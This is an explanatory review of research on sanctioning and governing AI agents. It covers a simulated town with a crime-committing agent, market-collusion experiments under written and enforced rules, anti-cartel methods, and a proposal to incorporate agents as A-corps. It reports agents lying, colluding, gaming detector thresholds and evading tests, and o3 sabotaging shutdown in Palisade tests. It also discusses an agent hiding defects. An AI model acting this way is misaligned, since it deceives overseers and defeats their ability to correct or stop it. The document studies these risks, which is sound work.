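Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that findings about deterrence in people only partly carry over to AI agents. Their figures suggest a simpler explanation for some of the result: the penalty was too small. Offenders gained 80 Influence from intimidation, the most common crime, and lost 210 if a report of it was upheld. A self-interested agent would therefore stop only if more than 38% of its crimes (80/210) led to an upheld report. The actual share was 14% with witnesses and 31% with the record, which made the expected penalty about 29 and 64 Influence, respectively. The researchers make a similar calculation and find that crime was still profitable in both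 versions. To make intimidation unprofitable at those rates, the penalty would have had to exceed about 590 with witnesses and 260 with the record.

Someone in Anchor's place who weighed only their own gains and penalties would therefore have carried on too. The study did not test what happens when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so it can't show that AI agents are impossible to deter.

A larger penalty might not have worked on Anchor either. In part of Study 2, the researchers switched off the effects of Influence, so crime no longer brought a useful reward. Crime fell in three of the six paired runs and rose in the other three. If the reward does not affect whether an agent commits crimes, a fine in the same points may well not deter it.

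Anchor's instructions explain its behavior better. Its profession is conflict mediator, but its profile, carried over from the original town, tells it to "manufacture productive conflict" and lists physical confrontations as one way to do so. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report against it as more conflict. If that reasoning reflects its actual motive, being reported made the crime more rewarding instead of discouraging it.

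The profile alone was not enough to produce a criminal. In the original town, an agent with the same profile running on Claude committed no crimes. In the mixed town, the agent with that profile ran on Gemini and committed three of the 237 crimes, while another agent on the same Gemini model, with a profile about controlling resources, committed 114. The original Grok town was also violent in a different way, with five agents breaking the rules by the end of the first day. Anchor's dominance in the rebuilt town probably came from a combination of its profile, its model and the way the new town worked.

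The other nine agents may have responded to the threat of punishment. In Study 2 they committed 39 crimes in the baseline, 18 with witnesses and 9 with the record. In Study 3 they committed 28 with witnesses and 11 with the record. They received only three of the sanctions in Study 3, so they can hardly have learned from punishment itself, but they had read about it in their instructions. In the record version they read that "a reported crime is always proven", and in the witness version only that it might be. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the effect comes from certain proof or from the wording.

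The difference could also be due to chance. The five runs of the record version in Study 2 had the same rules but produced 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes. With that much variation, a difference of a few dozen crimes across five runs is weak evidence. A test with several models, longer runs and an Anchor whose profile did not call for conflict would be more informative.

The contrast with people is also less sharp than the researchers suggest. They compare Anchor's indifference to sanctions with the deterrent effect of punishment in human societies, but that effect comes mainly from the threat of punishment. Anchor's record measures the effect of experiencing punishment, and Nagin's review gives little reason to expect that experience to deter human offenders much either, at least when the punishment is prison. Even so, few people would reoffend as quickly as Anchor typically did.

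In the simulated town, all 54 sanctions fell on Anchor, and nobody who could rewrite its profile had any reason to do so. Changing a sentence or two of that profile might have prevented more crime than the sanctions did. Similarly, if an employer told someone to pick fights and the police fined only the employee, the fights might well continue. California sends its notices about a driverless car to the company that runs it because the company can change the software.

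Only the operator can use that remedy. A business that deals with somebody else's agent usually can't see the agent's instructions, so it can't tell whether a penalty would affect the agent's behavior. The strongest practical argument for refusal is that it works without that knowledge.

### Penalties in other experiments

In other simulations, AI systems have responded strongly to punishment. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models play 10,000 people with ages, incomes and backgrounds based on national statistics. Each simulated person faced one decision, such as whether to shoplift from a luxury shop. Crime rose sharply when the researchers told the models that people rarely got into trouble for the offence. It fell as the threatened punishment became more severe, and in the results for one developed country it reached zero once serious consequences were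 likely.

The models in that experiment were predicting what a person would do. A model can have learned from its training data that people fear prison without having that fear, and the models faced no punishment for choosing the crime. The experiment shows that models can predict how punishment deters people, but not how an agent behaves while pursuing a goal of its own.

A smaller simulation by Wang and colleagues comes closer to that. One agent ran a company and tried to maximise its profit, partly by exploiting three workers. The company responded to fines because they reduced its profit. But when lawmakers raised the fines for one kind of exploitation, it switched to another that the law did not yet cover, using loopholes as human companies do.

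*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the same reading with a wider range of models. Six models played games in which each player does better by being selfish, but all do better if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. Without further rules, the newer models nearly always defected.

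The researchers then let the players sign contracts that moved points between them depending on their moves. Suppose a contract makes anyone who defects give the other player 2 points. Defecting gains 1 point whatever the other player does, but the defector is now certain to lose 2, so *p* × *S* exceeds *g* and even a selfish player should cooperate. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, contracts raised the average payoff across all the games from 0.07 to 0.80. It reached 0.70 when players could let a neutral mediator choose their moves, and 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly. Showing players a partner's past conduct raised it less, to 0.32 and 0.23 in two versions.

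These contracts differ from criminal penalties in that the players propose and accept them, and no authority has to catch anyone. Still, models instructed to collect points usually respond to losing them, which counts against the idea that AI agents ignore penalties. The older GPT-4o did poorly even with contracts, partly because it sometimes identified the best move but then picked one at random to stay unpredictable.

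Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, found that prevention beat punishment, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite in support of their own result. In this simulation, 18 agents produced goods and bartered them over 200 rounds, and a trader could take the other side's goods without handing over its own. The researchers compared eight sets of rules by how much benefit the honest agents got in total:

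| Rules | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A mediator that agents can ask to carry out a trade | 359 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and choose trading partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| A regulator with rising penalties | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| A court that hears complaints | 206 | 852 |
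| Punishment at the punisher's own expense | 189 | 685 |

From round 51 on, the researchers added saboteurs, simple programs that cheated in every trade. No penalty could have deterred them because they couldn't change their behavior. The totals are therefore a poor test of deterrence, but a useful test of how markets cope with cheats that penalties can't deter.

The first 50 rounds are a fairer comparison, and in them too, the court and the self-funded punishments left agents worse off than having no rules beyond communication. Ng and Shen attribute this to agents having to spend their own points on enforcement. An agent spent one point to inflict three points of damage on a cheat, and one point to file a complaint. Everyone benefits when a cheat stops, so each agent had a reason to leave enforcement to others. Similarly, in CoordX World, reporting required the victim to walk to the police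 station or exposed them to revenge.

The regulator watched every trade, so it needed no complaints. It fined agents that cheated too often or met certain other criteria, and eventually suspended them from trading for three rounds. The regulated market did as well as the unregulated one before the saboteurs arrived and better afterwards. The suspensions may explain part of that advantage, since they prevent cheating for as long as they last. The researchers ran each set of rules only once, so a difference of 7% over the whole period may mean little. They had adapted the regulator from an experiment in another simulated market, where penalties did reduce collusion between AI agents.

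Contracts raised cooperation in *CoopEval* but reduced trade in Ng and Shen's market. Agents there turned down many contracts, let others lapse and broke a fifth of those that came due. Each contract took several steps, and agents could always trade without one. A penalty that works in a simple game may fail if people or agents can choose not to sign up for it.

### What refusal leaves out

A rule can reject only the harmful actions it can recognise. Recognising them was easy in CoordX World because each crime had its own tool with no legitimate use. Most real actions are harmful only in some circumstances. A booking system cannot refuse all cancellations, so it has to check whose booking the agent wants to cancel. The researchers did not measure how much useful work a strict rule would prevent.

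Lies are even harder to prevent. No rule about permitted tools would have caught those told in the original Claude town or the barter market. In the Claude town, which had no crimes, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the ledger showed that it had some, the most in any of the five towns. In the barter market, the most effective saboteurs were language models that sent private messages about real trades and added false claims about the motives behind them, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Together with a flood of bait offers, these messages cut the honest agents' benefit by 13% even with the mediator in place.

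### When the host of the rules cheats

Refusal and punishment both require something to apply the rules. In the first three CoordX studies, a single honest engine did this. Study 4 divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which, Org C, had Anchor and three other agents.

In half of the 20 runs, Org C also hosted the platform. It ran the check that refused crimes, kept the only log and judged every report against it. In the other half, each organisation kept the signed record and checked it independently. An action went ahead only if both other organisations' systems accepted it. A report succeeded only if every organisation except the accused agent's own found the crime in the record.

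While Org C was honest, no crime got through under either arrangement. The researchers then programmed it to cheat. It skipped the check for its own agents, deleted their crimes from its log and, every four simulated hours, filed a false report against an innocent agent of another organisation.

| With Org C cheating | Org C as host | Shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes by Org C's agents | 71 | 0 |
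| Genuine complaints upheld | 0 of 42 | No crimes to report |
| False reports upheld | 55 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents of its own organisation. Those agents filed 15 of the 42 complaints, and the host ignored all 42. With the shared record, Org C's system approved 79 attempted crimes by its own agents, but the other two organisations' systems rejected all 79.

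These outcomes follow from the design, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge, since a host designed to uphold its own false reports will always uphold them. Two of the three researchers designed the CoordX protocol and all three designed its system of rules, so they had an interest in testing it in a setting where it would do well. But they published their code and data and reported the hypotheses that failed. Their results also show that an honest central host does just as well, which limits the case for CoordX to situations where the parties can't trust the host.

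The researchers expected the agents to stop filing useless complaints, or to strike back at Org C. Instead, agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, and nobody proposed expelling an Org C agent, although the rules allowed it. This may be partly because the agents were still told that the platform refused crimes and proved reported ones from the record. By contrast, in the labour simulation by Wang and colleagues, workers who faced a corrupt court filed about half as many lawsuits and turned to protest and sabotage. An overseer should not count on AI agents to notice that an institution has failed, at least when they have been told that it works.

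The shared record succeeded because no organisation could decide a case about its own agents. The Lord Chancellor's ruling for the canal company was overturned in 1852 on the same principle. A neutral host could follow it without special technology, if all the parties could agree on a host. The shared record also has weaknesses that the study did not explore. An action needs the approval of every other organisation, so a dishonest one could block its rivals' legitimate business. Org C never tried this, and no two organisations cheated together.

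## A written ban and an enforced ban in a simulated market

Blocking forbidden commands stopped crime in the simulated town, but a program can't simply block a company's decision to make fewer goods, because companies often have good reasons to do so. The decision does harm when rivals make it together to keep prices high, as cartels do. In January 2026, researchers tested two ways of preventing such collusion among AI agents that ran companies: a ban written into the agents' instructions, and a public rulebook with automatic fines. The rulebook greatly reduced collusion, while the written ban made little difference on average.

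### How two companies compete and collude

The experiment used a model of competition that the French economist Cournot published in 1838. Each company chooses how much to produce, and the total output sets the price. Suppose two companies make the same product for $40 a unit, and the price is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit they produce in total. If each makes 40 units, the price is $60 and each earns $800. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output. For example, it would earn $750 at either 30 or 50 units. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it serves here as the benchmark for competition.

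If both companies cut their output to 30 units, the price rises to $70 and each earns $900. Customers pay more for fewer goods. Each company is tempted to cheat, because going back to 40 units would raise its earnings to $1,000 and cut the other's to $750. But companies that compete over many rounds can keep the price up without communicating if each expects the other to retaliate, which is called tacit collusion.

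Companies that sell two products can also collude by dividing the market. Suppose company 1 makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and company 2 has the opposite costs. Under competition, each company makes about 47 units of its lower-cost product and 27 of the other, both products sell for about $63, and each company earns about $1,444. If they divide the market, so that each makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800.

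### Three sets of rules

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had language models run two companies in a market like this one. They instructed each agent to maximise its company's long-run profit. The agents could see the prices, quantities and profits of the last 30 rounds and kept notes from one round to the next, but they could not message each other. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three of a model with itself and three of different models. They ran each pairing 15 times under each set of rules, for a total of 90 runs per set.

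One set of runs had no rule against collusion. In another, the instructions prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. They also warned that someone might be monitoring the agents' decisions, but nothing happened to an agent that ignored the ban.

For the enforced ban, the researchers wrote a "governance graph", a public file that lists the states a company can be in, the permitted moves between them and the penalties attached. One program, the detector, compares each round's output with fixed thresholds. A second program applies the rules in this file and can make only the moves listed there. Neither program uses a language model. They do not interfere with the agents' decisions except during a suspension, and they record every step in a log that nobody can alter.

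Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) explain the reasons for this design in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. They cite tests in which models chose blackmail or deception while acknowledging that this broke their instructions, and they argue that agents that behave well alone may still drift into collusion in a group. They therefore want to make compliance the most profitable choice, whatever values an agent learned in training.

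### One company's path through the rulebook

Suppose company 2 has made almost nothing but product B for several rounds. It starts in the *active* state (good standing). The detector checks for four signs: companies changing their output in step, output that stays unusually similar, one company dominating a product, and a company specialising in one product. When the figures cross the thresholds, the company moves to *warning*. Its agent's instructions then include a notice that the company is under review until a certain round, with advice to diversify. The other company's agent can also see this status.

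If company 2 diversifies, the warning lapses and the company becomes active again. If it does not, it moves to *fined* and loses 35% of its profit for the round. The rate rises to 75% and then 100% if the violations continue, and the minimum fine is $200. A company that keeps coordinating can be *suspended*, which stops its production for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

A fined company can earn a credit by keeping the market less concentrated for two rounds, and can use the credit to lower its fine by one step. It then enters a *credited* state for a short time before becoming active again. If companies could not reduce their fines, one that already faced the highest fine would have little reason to change. A position paper, *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, similarly argues that sanctions on AI agents should be proportional and reversible.

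Not every company brought its rate back down. In one run, a company managed by GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028 in penalties by round 25 and still faced the 100% rate, with no clean rounds to its credit.

### What the rules changed

The researchers graded each run for collusion on a scale from 0 to 4. The grade depends on how much companies specialise in one product and how much one company dominates each product, compared with the competitive benchmark for the same costs.

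| Tier | Specialisation above the benchmark | Or concentration above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | None | None |
| 1, mild | Any | Any |
| 2, moderate | More than 25% | More than 15% |
| 3, strong | More than 75% | More than 50% |
| 4, severe | More than 150% | More than 80% |

A run is in tier 0 only if both measures are at or below the benchmark. A run can also reach tier 3 or 4 with somewhat lower figures if both measures are high. In the example above, a company that makes only its cheaper product is nearly four times as specialised as it would be under competition, which puts the run in the severe tier.

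| Models running the two companies | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| Average tier, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
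| Share of runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The enforced rulebook lowered the average tier in all six pairings. If the rulebook had no effect, all six would move in the same direction only about one time in 32. The written ban helped when Grok-4 Fast ran both companies, made things worse when GPT-5 Mini did, and otherwise changed little.

The researchers also report an effect size, Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual runs. The average with no rule is 1.28 tiers higher than with the enforced rulebook, and the spread is about one tier, so *d* is 1.28. By convention, an effect above 0.8 is large. If one picked a run at random from each group, the run without rules would have the higher tier about 72% of the time and the same tier about 17% of the time.

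The rulebook led to 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one of these. About a quarter of the runs still ended with strong or severe collusion, and none reached tier 0.

The tiers measure who makes which product, not the price customers pay. In the 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that the experiment builds on, agents often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. With the demand and costs in the example above, that run would count as severe even though the price would be $57.50, below the competitive $63. Average profits fell under the enforced rulebook, but the fines may explain part of the drop. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rulebook stopped companies from dividing the market, but weaker evidence that customers would have gained.

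### Why fines could work here

The agents were instructed to maximise profit, so a fine worked directly against their goal. The fines were also large. In the example, dividing the market brings each company an extra $356 a round, while a fine of 35% on a profit of $1,800 is $630. Collusion becomes unprofitable if the detector catches it in more than about 57% of rounds, or more than about 20% with a fine of 100% of profit. This is essentially the condition for deterrence in Becker's theory of crime, which the researchers also use.

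In CoordX World, the simulated town of Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the agent Anchor had a profile that called for conflict, and it gained from its crimes despite the penalties. In the market, the agents wanted money, a program checked every round, and the fines could take all of a company's profit.

Agents under the enforced rulebook also received a notice every round with their status and advice to diversify, which agents under the written ban did not. Some of the improvement may come from the advice rather than the fines. The comparison was also somewhat uneven because the researchers tried several versions of the rulebook in the same market before choosing one, although they tested the chosen version on new runs.

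*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) suggests that fines can work without advice. In its experiment, two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices instead of quantities. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, they averaged 0.57. When Garra fined companies that kept prices high, the average fell to 0.08. The agents saw only that their profits were lower, and a search of their notes found no clear sign that they suspected a regulator. Each condition had only seven runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

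### Where written rules have worked

Instructions can still affect prices, even though the written ban did poorly in the Cournot market. A warning that a regulator was watching lowered Garra's average from 0.57 to 0.24, although most runs remained above the competitive price. Changing the end of the instructions also had a large effect, even without a regulator. Agents told to avoid actions that "undermine profitability" charged well above the competitive price, while agents reminded that lower prices sell more goods charged slightly below it.

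Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Two GPT-5-mini agents with long-term goals charged 57% more than the competitive price. When given a simple instruction to avoid collusion, they charged 29% less. But in the Cournot market, the same model colluded more under the written ban.

The difference may come from what the agents had to understand. An agent that sets prices can obey a ban on collusion by charging less. To obey the ban in the Cournot market, an agent had to recognise that concentrating on its cheaper product counted as dividing the market. The ban also included an instruction to maximise its own company's profit, which the agent could reasonably take as a reason to specialise.

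A weaker model may misunderstand even the simpler version. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes tests of a small DeepSeek model in a market where the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.93. Agents told only to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid collusion, the average price rose to $1.90 and the companies' profits fell. The same kind of instruction worked better with the newer GPT-5.4.

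Fines from a "warden", another copy of the small model, made little difference in that market. They were usually a few per cent of profits, whereas fines under the Cournot rulebook were at least 35%.

Better models may make written bans more reliable, but someone still has to put the ban in the agents' instructions. Keppo and colleagues point out that companies may have no incentive to do so, and that authorities may be unable to check whether they have. A platform that runs the market can impose fines without seeing the instructions.

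### Tools from the fight against cartels

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) ask which methods that authorities use against human cartels could work on AI agents. Their study is mainly conceptual, but several experiments above test parts of it.

#### Sanctions

In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. Other penalties include prison and bans from bidding for public contracts. Equivalent penalties for an AI agent include lowering its score, taking away some of its tools and excluding it from a market, as a suspension under the Cournot rulebook does to a company.

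The main difficulty is deciding whom to punish. Investigators of a human cartel can trace a decision to particular managers, but collusion between AI agents may arise from their training or interactions without anyone asking for it. A developer can also relaunch a sanctioned agent with small changes and a clean record. The Cournot experiment avoided these problems because it had two fixed companies with one agent each.

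#### Leniency for the first to confess

The truck maker MAN revealed the cartel to the Commission and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Only the first member to confess gets full immunity, so each has reason to fear that another will confess first. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar incentive for pricing software. The first seller to cut its price receives a guaranteed income if the others punish it by cutting theirs. In theory, the guarantee makes every seller want to cut first, so the cartel collapses and nobody has to pay the guarantee.

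This version depends on what sellers do, so it could work on software that colludes unintentionally. Programmes that depend on confessions are harder to apply to AI agents. A manager who took part in a cartel knows about the agreement and can hand over emails, but an agent that has drifted into charging high prices may have nothing to report. Agents might also file false reports against rivals, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Retaliation is also a risk, as it was in the simulated town.

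#### Audits

Auditors of AI agents have fuller records to work from than investigators of people do, and they can also rerun events, which is impossible with people. Garra describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues returned a finished simulation to an earlier point, added a worry about price wars to an agent's notes and ran it again. Prices rose, which is evidence that such worries help keep prices high.

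Auditors of these markets have no incriminating emails to find, because the agents never talked. Competition law mostly punishes explicit agreements and largely permits tacit collusion, partly because people find collusion hard to sustain without talking. The agents' written reasoning is a poor substitute for emails as evidence. In the certification paper, researchers altered the small model's internal activity to make its pricing almost fully competitive or strongly collusive. An AI judge that read the agents' reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% in every case.

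The figures can mislead too. Agents with similar training may choose similar prices without responding to each other. Some coordination is also useful. In the Cournot market, a company that specialises in the product it can make more cheaply saves $10 on every unit it would otherwise have made at the higher cost. Customers benefit if the company passes on some of the saving, but lose if both companies restrict output. The rulebook penalises specialisation in either case.

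*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which is to check whether anyone punishes a member that undercuts the others. The test fits the usual theory of collusion well, since companies that keep prices high only because they fear retaliation should retaliate when a rival undercuts them. Outside a simulation, however, an authority has to wait for a member to undercut the others or send in its own seller to do so.

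#### Market design

Authorities can also arrange markets to make collusion harder to sustain. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others before they notice. The European Commission has stopped container shipping lines from announcing price rises they might not carry out, because the announcements could signal their intentions to rivals.

This approach seems to carry over well to AI agents. In Keppo and colleagues' main experiments, two agents with long-term goals charged 22% above the competitive price. This markup fell to 7% when one agent could not see the other's past prices. The markup was 36% with three sellers and 3% with five. Pairing a language model with an older kind of learning algorithm also prevented stable collusion.

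Mixing language models is less promising. A larger and a smaller version of the same model still charged 21% above the competitive price, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following. In the Cournot market, models from different companies divided the market about as much as identical ones. Measures that make collusion harder can also hinder honest business, since sellers may need the same information and channels to coordinate deliveries.

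#### Staff rotation

Some regulators rotate inspectors so that none becomes too close to the companies they inspect. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating both the agents in a market and the AI systems that watch them. Changing the overseer can help if agents have adapted to its weaknesses. A regulator can simply send another inspector, but rotating an AI overseer requires a different system, not just a new copy of the same model.

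Replacing the agents in the market may not be enough either. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) examines collusion that persists after researchers remove the incentive for it or replace one of the partners. It studies collusion that has already formed, whereas under the Cournot rulebook, the first sanction typically came around the fifth round, much earlier than a competition authority usually intervenes.

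### Satisfying the detector

Any detector measures signs of collusion rather than the harm itself, so agents that lose money whenever they cross a threshold may learn to stay just below it while keeping prices high. Human regulation has the same problem, often called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once it is a target.

This objection applies especially to the Cournot results because the detector and the collusion tiers use the same two measures, specialisation and concentration. An agent that had learned only to avoid triggering the detector would also have lowered the collusion tier. An independent measure, such as the price customers pay, would be a better check.

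Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage gaming. They propose stress-testing the rulebook for loopholes and using the logs to revise it, but they leave this to later research, so they don't yet have evidence that it works.

Idowu and colleagues recommend adding random audits, so that agents cannot predict when someone will examine them closely. They still expect a contest in which detectors and agents adapt to each other. The certification paper recommends testing agents before they enter a market, with tests that stay off the public internet and change often. Agents that recognise a test could still defeat it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with emissions tests.

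A market for AI agents could combine secret tests with a public rulebook, provided that the tests check for the harm the published rules forbid. The two seem to conflict, because a public rulebook is meant to let companies know what will happen to them and why. But tax authorities combine them by publishing the rules and penalties without announcing whose accounts they will examine.

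## A proposal to make AI agents identifiable by incorporating them

In the simulated market, each company kept one agent and one name throughout a run, so the enforcement program could always identify whom to fine. Outside an experiment, an authority that wants to penalise an AI agent first has to decide what counts as the agent.

### A thousand instances and one fraud

Suppose a small company uses an AI agent to let holiday flats. The agent runs as 1,000 instances, each dealing with one customer. On Monday night the company moves it to a newer version of its model. On Tuesday morning one instance takes a $4,000 deposit for a flat that does not exist, and by lunchtime that instance has ended. The other 999 have made ordinary bookings. Someone who wanted to suspend "the agent" could suspend any of at least four things.

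| Suspending | What it achieves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The instance | Nothing, because it has already ended | The next instance starts with the same model and instructions |
| The model | Stops every instance that runs on it | Also stops other companies' agents, and may not help if this company's instructions caused the fraud |
| The account on the letting platform | Stops all 1,000 instances there | The company can open another account or use another platform |
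| The task of taking deposits | Stops this kind of fraud and leaves other work running | A flaw in the model may appear in other tasks |

The best choice depends on the cause, which nobody knows on Tuesday morning. If the update made the model more likely to deceive, all 1,000 instances may have the flaw, as Waymo's cars did after a faulty release. If somebody tricked one instance with a planted message, the others are probably unaffected, and suspending the model would stop a lot of legitimate work.

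*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) draws a similar distinction between the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority that a person has delegated to it. Technology for identifying a running process is fairly mature, but it shows which program is running, not what the program will do next. Many organisations don't use it. In a survey the paper cites, 45.6% ran their agents on shared keys, which are passwords for software. If the 1,000 instances shared a key, the platform could not tell from the key which of them took the deposit.

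### Whom a penalty has to reach

*How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties an agent's action to a human principal. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision.

The article uses identical twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate the difficulty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. The law would have to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

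The same problem arises with the 1,000 instances. If they all pursue the company's total bookings, shutting one down barely hinders that goal. If each pursues only its own bookings, a penalty on the other 999 will not deter the one that cheats. Nobody can yet reliably determine a model's goals from its internal workings, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

A little evidence suggests that the existence of copies affects how models behave. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. This might mean that the models treated other copies as a kind of survival, although the dramatic wording may also have had an effect.

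### How an A-corp would work

The proposal would create a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people own and AI agents run. The aim is to avoid having to settle how many agents there are.

1. A person forms the A-corp and discloses who owns it. A public registry gives it a number and stores a public key, a code that anyone can use to check its signatures.
2. The A-corp owns the money, property and computing time that its agents use. It can make contracts and go to court in its own name.
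3. The owner gives a managing AI agent the private key, a secret code that produces the signatures. The manager can then do anything the law allows the A-corp to do.
4. The manager issues tokens with narrower powers to other agents. One token might allow purchases of up to $100, and another might allow an agent to read settings but not change them.
5. A bank or platform checks the signature and the token's limits before it goes ahead.

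An action with a valid signature would count as the A-corp's action, whichever instance took it. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp would have no such defence. It would also outlast its instances and models, as a company can outlast its original staff.

In the holiday-flat example, the owner forms an A-corp, puts $30,000 into it and gives the key to a managing agent, which issues 1,000 tokens. If each token allows deposits only for flats on an approved list, the payment on Tuesday morning fails, which prevents the fraud. If the tokens allow any deposit of up to $5,000, the payment goes through.

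When the customer complains, an investigator can trace the signature to the token, the token to the manager's key, and the key to the A-corp and its owner, even though the instance has ended and the model has changed. The customer can then sue the A-corp, and a court can take the $4,000 and any damages from its assets.

The loss is also meant to change how the agents behave. Almost any goal takes money and computing time, so a managing agent whose goal is to keep letting flats has a reason to check its instances, narrow their tokens, and share full control only with agents whose goals match its own. If it chooses badly, the A-corp runs out of money and stops operating. Arbel and colleagues expect this to leave mostly A-corps that act like single, coherent agents, which would provide thick identity without anyone having to look inside a model.

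That selection could be costly, because an A-corp fails only after its customers have lost money. It could also be unreliable, because an A-corp that hides its fraud well may survive as easily as an honest one.

The scheme also depends on agents signing what they do. An instance that used a stolen password to empty a customer's account would leave no signature to trace. The agent that removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist used an ordinary booking site, which would have had to ask for a credential to identify it. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law eventually to require agents to show credentials when they transact, and businesses to check them, much as banks must check who their customers are. They doubt voluntary use would be enough, because the victims of accidents never choose to deal with an agent and some customers prefer anonymity.

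### Whether agents have to care about penalties

One objection is that the proposal treats software as if it were human. People dislike losing money and fear prison, but an AI agent may feel nothing. Arbel and colleagues reply that penalties do not require feelings. A system need only act as if it pursues goals, changing its behaviour when one option serves those goals less well than another. They point out that even *E. coli* bacteria change direction in response to nutrients and toxins. An agent that lets flats will let fewer of them if it loses its computing budget, and a capable agent can take that into account even if it feels nothing.

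This is a good answer to the charge of anthropomorphism, but it leaves open whether a particular agent behaves that way. In the experiments on sanctions, models instructed to earn points or profit usually responded to losing them, but Anchor, whose profile called for conflict, did not. The agent's time horizon also matters, because an instance whose only task is to close one booking by lunchtime loses nothing if the A-corp goes bankrupt next year. The scheme therefore relies on a manager that has longer-term goals and can control the instance.

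*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues against trying to recreate punishment for AI agents. Most systems now in use have no lasting preferences about their own future. A language model often remembers nothing from one request to the next unless developers add a memory.

DeBardeleben accepts that future systems might care about their reputation or continued operation. But giving an agent something to lose also gives it a reason to resist being switched off, and DeBardeleben adds that it might hide defects to keep its authority. In the example, a managing agent that discovers the false booking could report it and lose some of the A-corp's money, or it could delete the complaint. People face the same temptation, and the law can punish a cover-up more harshly than the original mistake, but only if someone discovers it.

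Arbel and colleagues answer in part that if agents identify with the A-corp, they have less reason to object when someone switches off a single instance, because the A-corp and its property continue. They admit that instances might still care about themselves. Their answer also gives agents a reason to resist the dissolution of the A-corp, the most severe penalty in the scheme. Arbel and colleagues add that capable agents will seek resources anyway, and that a lawful way to hold resources makes secret ways less attractive.

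The Palisade tests give each side some support. The models resisted shutdown without owning anything, so property is not the only source of the problem. But resistance rose when the models learned they had more to lose. A stake therefore seems hard to justify for the many agents that do short tasks and have no lasting goals. It makes more sense for an agent that already manages money for months at a time, provided someone outside the A-corp can inspect its records.

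### Leaving responsibility with people

A simpler approach is to give each agent an identifier that leads to its operator. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording each agent instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, and the limits and expiry of its authority. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends similar identifiers, and advises companies to repeat the checks behind them when an agent's model changes. Under this system, the holiday-letting company would have had to renew its agent's credentials after Monday's update. The customer could trace the fraud to the company and sue it directly, and the company could restore the old version.

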